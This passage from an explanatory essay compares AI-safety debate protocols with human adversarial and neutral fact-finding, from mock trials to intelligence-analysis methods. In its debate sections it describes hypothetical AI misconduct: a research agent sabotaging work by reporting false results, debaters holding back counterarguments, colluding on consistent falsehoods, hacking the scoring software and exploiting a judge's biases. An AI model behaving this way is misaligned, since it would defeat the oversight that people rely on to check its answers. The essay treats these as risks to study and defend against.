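The 2018 theorem also assumes that the honest debater can do infeasible amounts of computation. To win the prime-counting game honestly for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, Alice must know the exact count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Because no debater can carry out that many steps, training will not produce this honest strategy.

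Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. Both the honest debater and the judge are therefore efficient. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The question must be one that an explicit procedure could settle. The procedure may be far too long for a person to follow, and some of its steps may call for human judgment.
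2. Alice carries out the procedure and records the result of every step.
3. Bob either accepts the record or points to one step that does not follow from the earlier ones.
4. The judge checks that step alone.

The method is more complicated when a procedure involves random events. Irving and colleagues noticed that Alice could choose these events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A protocol can prevent this by building each random draw from numbers that both debaters supply, so that neither controls it. The judge can still only estimate the probabilities at a disputed step, so small errors in these estimates must not change the answer much.

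The main assumption, made in the first step, is that someone can write the procedure down and the honest debater can complete it. In the 600-digit example, searching every range for a factor is an explicit procedure, but neither debater can finish it. Experts often know from experience or a general principle that a conclusion is wrong, without having worked through every step of the argument for it. Doubly-efficient debate offers them little protection against an obfuscated argument.

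### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the second debater's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one subclaim and argues that his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way.

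Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true. One is false, but Bob doesn't know which. He can still defeat the argument by giving each subclaim a probability of 99.7%. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the conclusion fails. To rescue it, Alice must show that one of Bob's estimates is much too low, but his estimates are only 0.3 percentage points too low for the 999 true subclaims, and too high for the false one.

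But the same tactic would defeat a true argument with 1,000 necessary steps. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds despite small errors. If the conclusion follows whenever at least 600 of the 1,000 subclaims are true, Bob's estimate of 99.7% for each subclaim doesn't weaken it. To cast doubt on the conclusion, he would have to cut his estimates to below 60% on average, and Alice could then win by picking one that was far too low.

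This requirement is called the stability assumption. Buhl and colleagues write that the result must not be sensitive to small variations in the probabilities. If it is, the protocol returns no answer, which is safer than a wrong answer. But the protocol is of little use if most important questions turn out to be unstable.

### A safety case that depends on debate

Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

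The argument has four stages. First, training must bring the debaters close to their best possible play. Second, good play must imply that the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training during use must stop that fraction from growing. Fourth, the work must be of a kind in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster. The first stage needs evidence that the debaters are not holding back, for instance by never using a good counterargument in order to keep people from learning it. Nobody yet knows how to get such evidence robustly. The second stage needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and sufficiently reliable human judgments. Buhl and colleagues do not think that their sketch could support a strong argument for safety today.

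Debate works only if each side exposes the other's false statements, so holding back matters most when both debaters do it. Irving and colleagues kept the game strictly competitive for this reason. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then collude on statements that are consistent but false. They also warned that a capable debater might break into the software that runs the debate and change the scoring so that both sides always win.

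### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so a debate of a million statements would be useless if they had to read them all. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

Their method has Alice write out every step of a computation while Bob points to one error. They call this cross-examination too, although nobody asks a question. If the computation has about a million steps (2^20), Bob needs 20 bits to say which step is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it, which makes 23. In general,

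bits inspected ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

so doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. There is also a lower limit. A judge who inspects k bits can be influenced by at most 2^k different positions, so a question that depends on n separate facts requires at least log₂ n bits. The main theorem is that every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Letting the judge choose at random what to read brings no improvement in the most important cases.

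The count is in bits, not human judgments, and it leaves out the effort of understanding what a step means. It also assumes that the judge knows the layout of the whole computation and so can tell what the disputed step should have produced. When a verdict depends on one check, a single mistake by the judge decides the case.

### Judges who share a mistake

Random mistakes by the judge would do limited damage, but predictable ones are far worse because a debater can steer towards them. Suppose a judge correctly classifies every number up to 100 as prime or not prime, except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. This judge is 99% accurate, but if the question is how many primes there are up to 100, Alice can say 26 instead of 25, place the extra one at 91, and win every time. The digit experiment shows the same pattern. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but successful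 lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9.

Carro and colleagues describe *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) about judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases. The paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that juries with varied members might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had also suggested a majority vote among several judges.

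If each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But if the liar finds a claim on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%. Adding jurors therefore helps only if enough of them are free of the bias that the liar has found.

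Early evidence suggests that independence among AI judges is hard to get. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of models judged whether answers were correct. The best three-member jury from five strong models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven. When they gave most members of a panel the same false belief and ran them all on the same model, majority voting preserved the error. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Judges in the varied panels had both different models and different personas, so it is unclear which difference helped.

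### What contested empirical claims lack

The theory requires debaters of equal ability who both try to win. A developer can make AI debaters equal by using two copies of the same model, but this may also make collusion easier. Most parties to a real dispute want to win, but they often have unequal money and expertise. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

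The theory of debate also requires a judge whose errors are not systematic. This condition tends to fail for contested claims because people often hold strong opinions about them before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion is already believable. They do not know whether human judges are good enough for the theory to apply. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by limiting their safety case to technical questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

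Contested claims most clearly violate the condition that the dispute must break into parts the judge can check. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater who relies on many pieces of weak evidence should state a confidence for each, so that the opponent can attack any figure that is too high. They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, and are unsure about other cases. The illness example has the right form, because multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. If one side claims odds of 1 to 30 against the factory, the other can ask for the five ratios and dispute the 1/20 for flat hospital admissions. But the debate then ends with how probable flat admissions would be if the factory were making people ill, which nobody can check the way the judge checked whether 15 is prime. Whether the five pieces are independent is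 also a matter of judgment.

The example is also unstable. If each of the five ratios should be 25% higher, the correct odds for the factory are 1.25^5 × 1/3, or slightly more than even, instead of 1 to 3. A debate that required stability might have to end without an answer. The 2018 game allows a similar outcome, since the judge can reward a debater who successfully argues that the question cannot be settled.

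Some disputes also depend on facts that neither debater can show to the judge. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on training with feedback from AI models, instructs judges of mathematical answers to reject any solution that cites an advanced outside result without proving it, because the debater might have invented the result. A judge who applied that rule to a dispute about history or medicine would have to reject almost everything, since nearly all the evidence comes from records and studies that the judge did not witness.

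None of these theorems compares debate with an even-handed reviewer. They assume that the judge cannot trust anyone. A trusted reviewer could just report the answer, while an untrusted one would count as a single party who must supply a checkable proof. The models also leave out what the economists studied, such as how hard a neutral team searches and what it costs to make it search.

Irving and colleagues discuss one design without an adversary, called amplification. A person divides a hard question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE, so opponents are not needed to solve problems in that class. They see a practical advantage in having opponents, because in amplification a person has to think of the subquestion that would expose an error, while in debate the other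 side has a reason to find it.

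## Experiments comparing partisan and neutral investigators

The case for debate rests partly on the claim that an opponent is motivated to look for errors a neutral investigator would miss. Psychologists and economists have tested this claim on people since the 1970s. Several of their experiments include a neutral condition, which most AI experiments lack, and many are modeled on courts.

### How courts divide the work

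In an adversarial court, the parties' lawyers gather the evidence, choose the witnesses and do most of the questioning. The judge or jury decides based on what the lawyers present. In an inquisitorial court, officials who represent neither party do much of this work. In serious French criminal cases, for example, an examining magistrate questions suspects and witnesses and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Other judges then try the case.

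Real courts differ less than these descriptions suggest. French courts issued 1.1 million criminal rulings in 2005, but examining magistrates took on only 33,000 new cases. The police investigated most of the others under prosecutors' supervision. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the main early experiments in 1977, note that lawyers suggest most of the evidence in both systems. The bigger difference is who asks the questions. In continental Europe the judge asks most of them, although the lawyers may add their own.

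### Who keeps searching

Defenders of the adversarial system often argue that using two partisan lawyers is the surest way to uncover all the relevant facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this argument on 104 first-year law students. Each student acted as an attorney in an invented case about two friends, Adams and Zemp. Zemp had knocked Adams down and thrown something towards him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allows.

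The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter and then chose which ones to pass to the judge. They paid in points, which they believed would partly determine their earnings. Each fact they bought cost more than the last, much as an investigator's work gets harder once the obvious sources run out.

Half of the students were advocates, who had to advance one party's interests and expected to earn more if that party won. The other half were neutral attorneys, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student learned whether the attorney on the other side was an advocate or neutral.

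The experimenters arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts that a student bought to favour that student's side. For a neutral student facing an advocate, the experimenters counted the facts against the advocate's client. If both students were neutral, the experimenters counted the facts for one party, chosen arbitrarily. The table gives the average number of facts that students bought.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Neutral students | Advocates |
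|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Advocates searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them, buying 28% more facts. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 3.3% of the time. The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, neutral students bought slightly more facts than advocates, 22.0 compared with 21.7.

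Lind and colleagues explain the pattern by what each student needed the facts for. A neutral student could stop once confident about what had happened. An advocate with a strong or balanced case could stop at about the same point, but one with a weak case had to keep looking for evidence that might win the case. On this account, taking a side makes people diligent only if they also expect to lose. That fits the illness example, where the cluster of cases and the new furnace had made the factory look guilty, so the factory's advocate was the one with a motive to find the freezer samples.

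The experiment does not test the Dewatripont-Tirole model, in which a lone investigator is paid only if the decision maker changes the status quo, and so has a reason to investigate only one side. The neutral students had no such incentive.

The main result comes from 16 advocates and 16 neutral students. Lind and colleagues compared the two groups at three levels of favourable evidence, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a probability below about 1.7%, and the main result's was 3.3%. The two null results are also uncertain, because an experiment with groups of 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology.

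Diamond and Zeisel raise a different doubt. Each student had only one case to win or lose, while a working lawyer has many. A busy public defender who finds that a case looks bad may seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a more promising client. Lawyers might then do no extra searching for evidence in weak cases, or might even search harder in the stronger ones.

### What the judge sees

Advocates reported almost none of the facts that were unfavourable to their side, while neutral students reported favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the proportions in which they had found them. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what a judge would receive from two attorneys together. The table shows one party's share of the facts that each kind of pair presented. In the column for mixed pairs, the advocate represents that party.

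| Party's share of the facts found | Two neutral attorneys | One advocate and one neutral attorney | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

With two advocates, a lopsided case reached the judge looking more balanced than it was. The search figures account for almost all of this shift. When two advocates faced each other, the one with 25% of the facts bought 27.5 on average, about 6.9 of them favourable. The one with 75% bought 17.0, about 12.8 of them favourable. If each had presented only the favourable facts, and no fact had appeared twice, the weaker party's share would have been

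6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) = 35%

which is very close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues report. If both had bought the same number of facts, the share would have been exactly 25%. The two one-sided presentations would have cancelled out, so unequal effort distorted the record. In the patient files model of Froeb and Kobayashi, both sides read equally many files, and so the jury there arrives at the true share.

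The advocates' extra search also did not give the judge more facts. In lopsided cases, pairs of advocates presented an average of 18.1 different facts and neutral pairs 19.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The weaker side's extra facts replaced facts that its opponent had not bought or that one of the two advocates had withheld.

When a neutral attorney was paired with an advocate, the record moved about ten percentage points towards the advocate's client, whichever party the facts favoured. The neutral attorney presented facts for both parties, and the advocate then added more for one. An even-handed agency may face the same problem if it hears from a company's lawyers and from nobody on the other side.

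Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in the tendency towards balance. The first facts an investigator finds may be unrepresentative, and neutral investigators pass that error on to the judge. An advocate who is losing keeps searching, which partly corrects the error. They concede that if the first facts were representative, this further search will lead the judge to underestimate the stronger case.

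How often the correction helps depends on how much evidence has already been gathered. Suppose that all the evidence that exists is evenly split and each fact is drawn from it at random. A given party will then have at most one of the first four facts in its favour 31% of the time, but at most five of the first 20 only 2% of the time, so a 25 to 75 split is hard to attribute to chance after 20 purchases. Further search is more useful when the first investigators looked in the wrong places, as in the illness example, where the neutral team never learned of the freezer. The experiment could not show this benefit because every fact came from the same source.

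Lind and colleagues also did not have a judge decide the case; they only counted facts. A judge would be misled unless they knew that losing advocates search harder and allowed for it.

### One presenter or two

The same researchers had earlier studied the judge. The legal theorist Lon Fuller had argued that people tend to settle too quickly on a familiar explanation, and that hearing an advocate for each side prevents this. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested his argument in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*.

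In the procedure Diamond and Zeisel describe, every participant acted as a judge and heard 50 short factual statements about one case. Half indicated that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. Some participants first heard about a series of other cases, in most of which the same kind of act had been unlawful. Then either one person read out all 50 statements, or one read the 25 supporting the defendant and another read the 25 against him.

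Participants who had heard about the other cases were more likely to find the defendant guilty. This effect was smaller with two presenters than with one. The side that spoke last also had more influence, so a comparison of the two designs has to vary the order of speakers.

This comparison is closer to symmetric review than consultancy is, because the single presenter presented the evidence for both answers. It isolates the effect of presentation, since everyone heard the same statements and nobody searched for evidence. But it leaves out the part of symmetric review in which the team weighs the evidence by a common standard.

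Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what advocates say because they expect bias, but listen less critically to a single presenter because they trust that person to be balanced. This explanation is incomplete, because judges who discount the evidence should, if anything, rely more on their earlier beliefs, and participants with two presenters relied on them less. Fuller's idea fits this result better, since a suspicious judge may find it harder to read each ambiguous fact as a sign of guilt when a named person speaks for the defendant.

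Reducing the influence of earlier beliefs does not always improve a verdict, because well-founded beliefs should affect it. Courts have reason to treat any such influence as bias, since other people's offences should not count against a defendant. In a dispute about a factory or a virus, however, the rate at which similar claims have proved true is legitimate evidence. The experiment had no correct verdict, so it cannot show which judges were more accurate.

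### When one party hides a decisive fact

Economists later ran experiments in which one party deserved to win and the other knew a fact that would prove it. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the whole inquiry and a referee listened silently before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses with an interest in the result.

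The inquisitorial procedure revealed the truth more often and led to more accurate decisions when the deserving party had no idea what the opponent was hiding. If the deserving party had a clue to the hidden fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

A clue probably matters because the opponent learns from it what to ask. Suppose only the accuser in the illness case knows about the frozen blood samples. A factory lawyer who has heard that the laboratory keeps old samples will ask about them at once. Without that clue, the lawyer may spend the time attacking the map of cases. An official who routinely asks every witness for older records might still find the samples.

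Sometimes the decisive fact stays hidden under either procedure. Shin's model implies that adversarial judges should then have an advantage, because they can treat silence as evidence against whichever party was better placed to find proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that participants acting as judges did not reason this way. In the published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

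In the earlier numerical version of Shin's argument, the adversarial judge does better than the lone arbitrator only by drawing the right conclusion from silence. A judge who guesses after silence is right 75% of the time instead of 85%, which is no better than the arbitrator.

Adversarial judges in the experiment were more inclined than inquisitorial judges to divide the disputed sum equally. Equal division may be a reasonable way to settle a dispute over money, but on a factual question it amounts to answering 50%, which ignores whatever the silence revealed. Block and Parker used part of the data that Block and colleagues had collected, so their results are a closer analysis of the same experiment rather than a second test.

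In *Nothing but the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had jurors choose between two answers to mathematics problems, with help from two experts who knew the right answer but had opposing interests and could lie. Competition alone produced enough honest statements to improve the jurors' decisions, although game theory predicted that the jurors would learn nothing because they had no reason to believe either expert.

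Competition between experts helped on its own, but it helped more with safeguards. Experts told the truth more often, and jurors chose better, when experts faced a penalty for lying or a threat that someone would verify their statements. Letting the experts exchange reasons brought similar gains. The reasons may have been unusually useful here because a juror can sometimes follow a mathematical argument to its end. The main comparison was between competing experts with and without safeguards, so it does not show whether jurors would have done better with one neutral expert.

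### Coming to believe one's own side

The advocates discussed so far distort the evidence on purpose. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models such an advocate as weighing the larger gain from winning with a more extreme reading of the evidence against the lower chance of winning with it. But advocates may also deceive themselves. Self-deception would matter even in front of a careful judge, because an advocate who sincerely believes a weak argument cannot say how weak it is and has less reason to look for its flaws.

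*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role skews how a person interprets the evidence and what they believe, and that their motives and emotions shift to match. In experiments that Simon and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Adversarial Mindset*, people assigned to one side of a dispute came to see the evidence in that side's favour.

The law students' choices may show a trace of the same thing. On a scale where 0 means passing on the facts as found and 1 means passing on only favourable ones, advocates who faced a neutral attorney averaged 0.95 and those who faced another advocate averaged 0.85. Advocates therefore disclosed more unfavourable facts when they had a tougher opponent, which is odd. Lind and colleagues suggest that these advocates were so keen to win that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. They report as support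 that advocates who overestimated how much of the evidence was on their side also tended to pass on more unfavourable facts.

Diamond and Zeisel offer a simpler explanation. An advocate who expects the opponent to reveal a damaging fact may mention it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own clients about a criminal record. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, the prospect of exposure made the advocates a little more candid, and self-deception played no part. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

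Stronger evidence comes from competitive debating. Outside experiments, people mostly argue for what they already believe, so a link between their side and their beliefs is weak evidence that arguing for a side changes beliefs. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying international competitions whose organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the position they were assigned, and their beliefs about related facts moved towards it.

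The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after the two sides had exchanged arguments for an hour, and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers. This happened even though the participants were experienced debaters, who often have to defend positions they do not hold. The result supports keeping the judge separate from the advocates, since hearing the other side's case did not return the debaters to a neutral view. It does not show that the judges of such debates were misled.

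Courts rely on expert witnesses to be objective whoever pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, using two standard instruments for estimating how dangerous an offender is. The researchers led some of the experts to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

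Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution's group would then score the same offender higher than one from the defence's group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. The effect was stronger on the instrument that leaves more to the scorer's judgment.

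The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so the gap cannot come from lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them. In real cases lawyers do choose, which probably widens the gap. Because the experiment had no group working for the court, its results don't show which side's experts shifted their scores or how far. A judge who averaged the two sides' scores would be about right if both had shifted equally but wrong by half the gap if only one had, and would have no way to tell which had happened.

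This kind of evidence bears on proposals to make the use of experts non-adversarial. *Lessons From Inquisitorialism* recommends this for American criminal trials, along with more control by the judge and required unsworn testimony by the defendant, and argues that such a hybrid would produce fewer wrongful results than the present system. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues only partly supports the recommendation about experts, since a court-appointed expert who makes a mistake may have no opposing expert to point it out.

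### Old samples and artificial courts

The early experiments came from one research group, led by Thibaut and Walker, and used mostly students. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that students can stand in for the adults whom courts serve, and call for replications with more representative people. Thibaut and Walker did repeat some of their work in England, France and Germany, but the foreign results that Diamond and Zeisel describe concern which procedure students prefer. Students in those three countries and the United States preferred the adversarial one. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, likewise concludes that experimental subjects invariably prefer it, whatever procedure their own country uses.

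People's preference for a procedure is weak evidence of its accuracy. Students may like having their own lawyer because it gives them more control over how their case is put. People who only watched a trial were more satisfied when there were two attorneys, but whether an attorney was on the client's side or had been chosen by the client made no further difference. Observers might therefore be just as satisfied with two neutral presenters.

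The inquisitorial conditions were also artificial. Diamond and Zeisel call some of them parodies of real courts, such as one in which the judge learns about the case only by questioning the parties and stops whenever he feels ready to decide. Showing that an adversarial procedure works better than that one does not show that common-law courts outperform French or German ones, where lawyers on both sides can propose evidence and ask questions. Diamond and Zeisel add that the best procedure may lie between the extremes the experiments compared.

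The evidence that partisans are biased is stronger than the evidence that they search longer. The law students' choices clearly show that advocates slant what they present, and experiments that randomly assigned practised debaters and working experts to a side provide evidence that the assignment changes what people believe. The finding that partisans keep searching when neutral people stop depends much more heavily on 32 students in 1973, and it applied only to partisans who were losing.

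## Experiments on even-handed methods and assigned dissent

The neutral students in the mock-trial experiments were told to be fair but had no method for weighing what they found. Intelligence agencies have a written method for this, and researchers have tested it on working analysts. Other researchers have studied groups that work as one team but appoint a member to object.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

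Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses in the 1970s. He thought that most analysts intuitively chose the answer that seemed most likely and then checked whether the evidence supported it. Because much of the evidence usually fits several answers, they could easily find support for a wrong one. This is a form of confirmation bias, which Nickerson defines in *Confirmation Bias* (1998) as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs.

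Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. In the illness case they would look like this:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with people of different backgrounds. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, and drop only those that the evidence counts against.
2. List the evidence and assumptions, including things that should have happened under some hypothesis and did not, such as a rise in hospital admissions.
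3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. The doubling of recorded cases goes, because each explanation accounts for it. Reword or add hypotheses if necessary.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
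6. Check how far the conclusion depends on one or two items, and whether those could be mistaken or faked. Someone should go back to the laboratory and check the labels on the frozen samples.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion, such as a fall in cases while the furnace is shut for repairs.

The third step is what makes this a form of symmetric review, since the analyst asks the same question of every hypothesis.

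### Marks against a hypothesis and likelihood ratios

Heuer lets analysts choose their own notation. Current training materials use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. The table applies this method to the illness case and adds a third hypothesis, that some unspecified cause is at work. Each percentage is an invented probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The percentages for the factory and better-testing hypotheses give the same likelihood ratios as before. A probability below 25% gets −2, one from 25% to just under 50% gets −1, exactly 50% gets 0, and anything above 75% gets +2.

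| Evidence | Factory | Better testing | Unspecified cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases cluster downwind | 80% (+2) | 20% (−2) | 50% (0) |
| Rise began after the new furnace | 80% (+2) | 40% (−1) | 50% (0) |
| Similar rise in towns without a factory | 30% (−1) | 90% (+2) | 50% (0) |
| Hospital admissions flat | 40% (−1) | 80% (+2) | 50% (0) |
| Old blood samples show nearly as many cases | 20% (−2) | 80% (+2) | 50% (0) |
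| **Sum of the negative ratings** | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| **Product of the five probabilities** | 1.5% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Counting inconsistencies puts the unspecified cause first, because a hypothesis that predicts nothing specific never conflicts with the evidence. Multiplying the probabilities puts better testing first. If the three hypotheses start equally likely, better testing ends at about 50%, the unspecified cause at 34% and the factory at 17%. Summing only the negative ratings gives better testing no credit for its three confident predictions that came true. Including the positive ratings gives it +3 and the other two hypotheses 0, which puts it first again.

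Heuer distrusted supporting evidence because an analyst can compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis, and most of it will fit the rival hypotheses too. Likelihood ratios already account for this, since evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well has a ratio of 1 and does not favor either one. Heuer also borrowed from science the principle that researchers should try to refute hypotheses. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but when a claim is about a single event, such as what made a town ill, researchers rarely find evidence that would be impossible if the claim were true.

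The ratings are also coarse, so two analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both think that five pieces of evidence count mildly against one hypothesis and three count strongly against its rival. The first analyst rates each mild item −1 and each strong item −2, so the totals are −5 and −6 and the first hypothesis leads. The second reserves −2 for evidence that would be nearly impossible if the hypothesis were true, and so rates every item −1. The totals are then −5 and −3, and the rival leads.

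Analysis of competing hypotheses also gives no guidance on how to combine new evidence with the prior odds of each hypothesis, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

These objections apply to the scoring rule more than to the matrix. Heuer called the ranking by minuses rough and told analysts to trust their own judgment over the matrix. He also suggested they could fill the cells with probabilities, as in the table. An analyst who does this and multiplies down the columns, starting from sensible prior odds, has done the likelihood calculation.

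### Tests on analysts

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an early test of the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found it had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes his results as mixed, because the method helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

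Cheikes and colleagues ran a larger exercise, which the same team later published in a journal (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008). They asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were a crewman who rammed the powder bags too hard, friction that produced a spark, and a suicidal gun captain with an incendiary device. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four equal batches. The researchers designed the first two batches to favour the ramming and suicide theories, and the full set to favour friction. Half the participants learned the method from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others used no set method.

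Both groups still gave the ramming theory the most weight at the end. Those using the matrix gave ramming 36 points out of 100 and friction 32, while the others gave ramming 43 and friction 29. The difference in how far the groups had moved could easily be due to chance. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

Participants showed the bias by giving more weight to evidence for a hypothesis they already favoured. They mistook supporting evidence for opposing evidence, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation between confidence in a hypothesis and the rating of the next batch of evidence for it was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the method made no reliable difference (0.18 without it and 0.30 with it). The apparent benefit to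 novices is uncertain, because it comes from seven people who used the method and five who did not, and the statistical test counted each person nine times.

Dhami and colleagues tested accuracy by asking fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. A randomly chosen half took the organisation's half-day course in the method before the experiment. The other half took it afterwards and worked however they liked during the experiment. If the 12 characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

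| Result | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of which clues were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be assessed |
| Named the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
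| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the course did not help than that it did harm. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average.

The trained analysts were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But the trained analysts who judged the clues best were no more accurate about the tribes than the rest, probably because they neglected the tribes' shares of the population. The clues alone support the Acanda about as well as the Conda. Dividing each tribe's correct probability by its share of the population, which removes the effect of the prior odds, gives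 8/5 for the Acanda and 46/30 for the Conda. The Conda is the better answer only because that tribe is six times as large. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts ended with at least two tribes tied, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four.

Applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' estimates improved accuracy more than the training did. Changing each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts then cut it to 9, and averaging just three analysts achieved most of that reduction. But much of the gain from averaging was a mathematical effect, since averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount.

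Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, made the task more realistic by giving 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. People who used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who used no method. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help.

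All these experiments compare the method with unaided judgment or with another technique. None includes advocates, so they don't directly test whether symmetric review is better or worse than debate.

### What the defenders can reply

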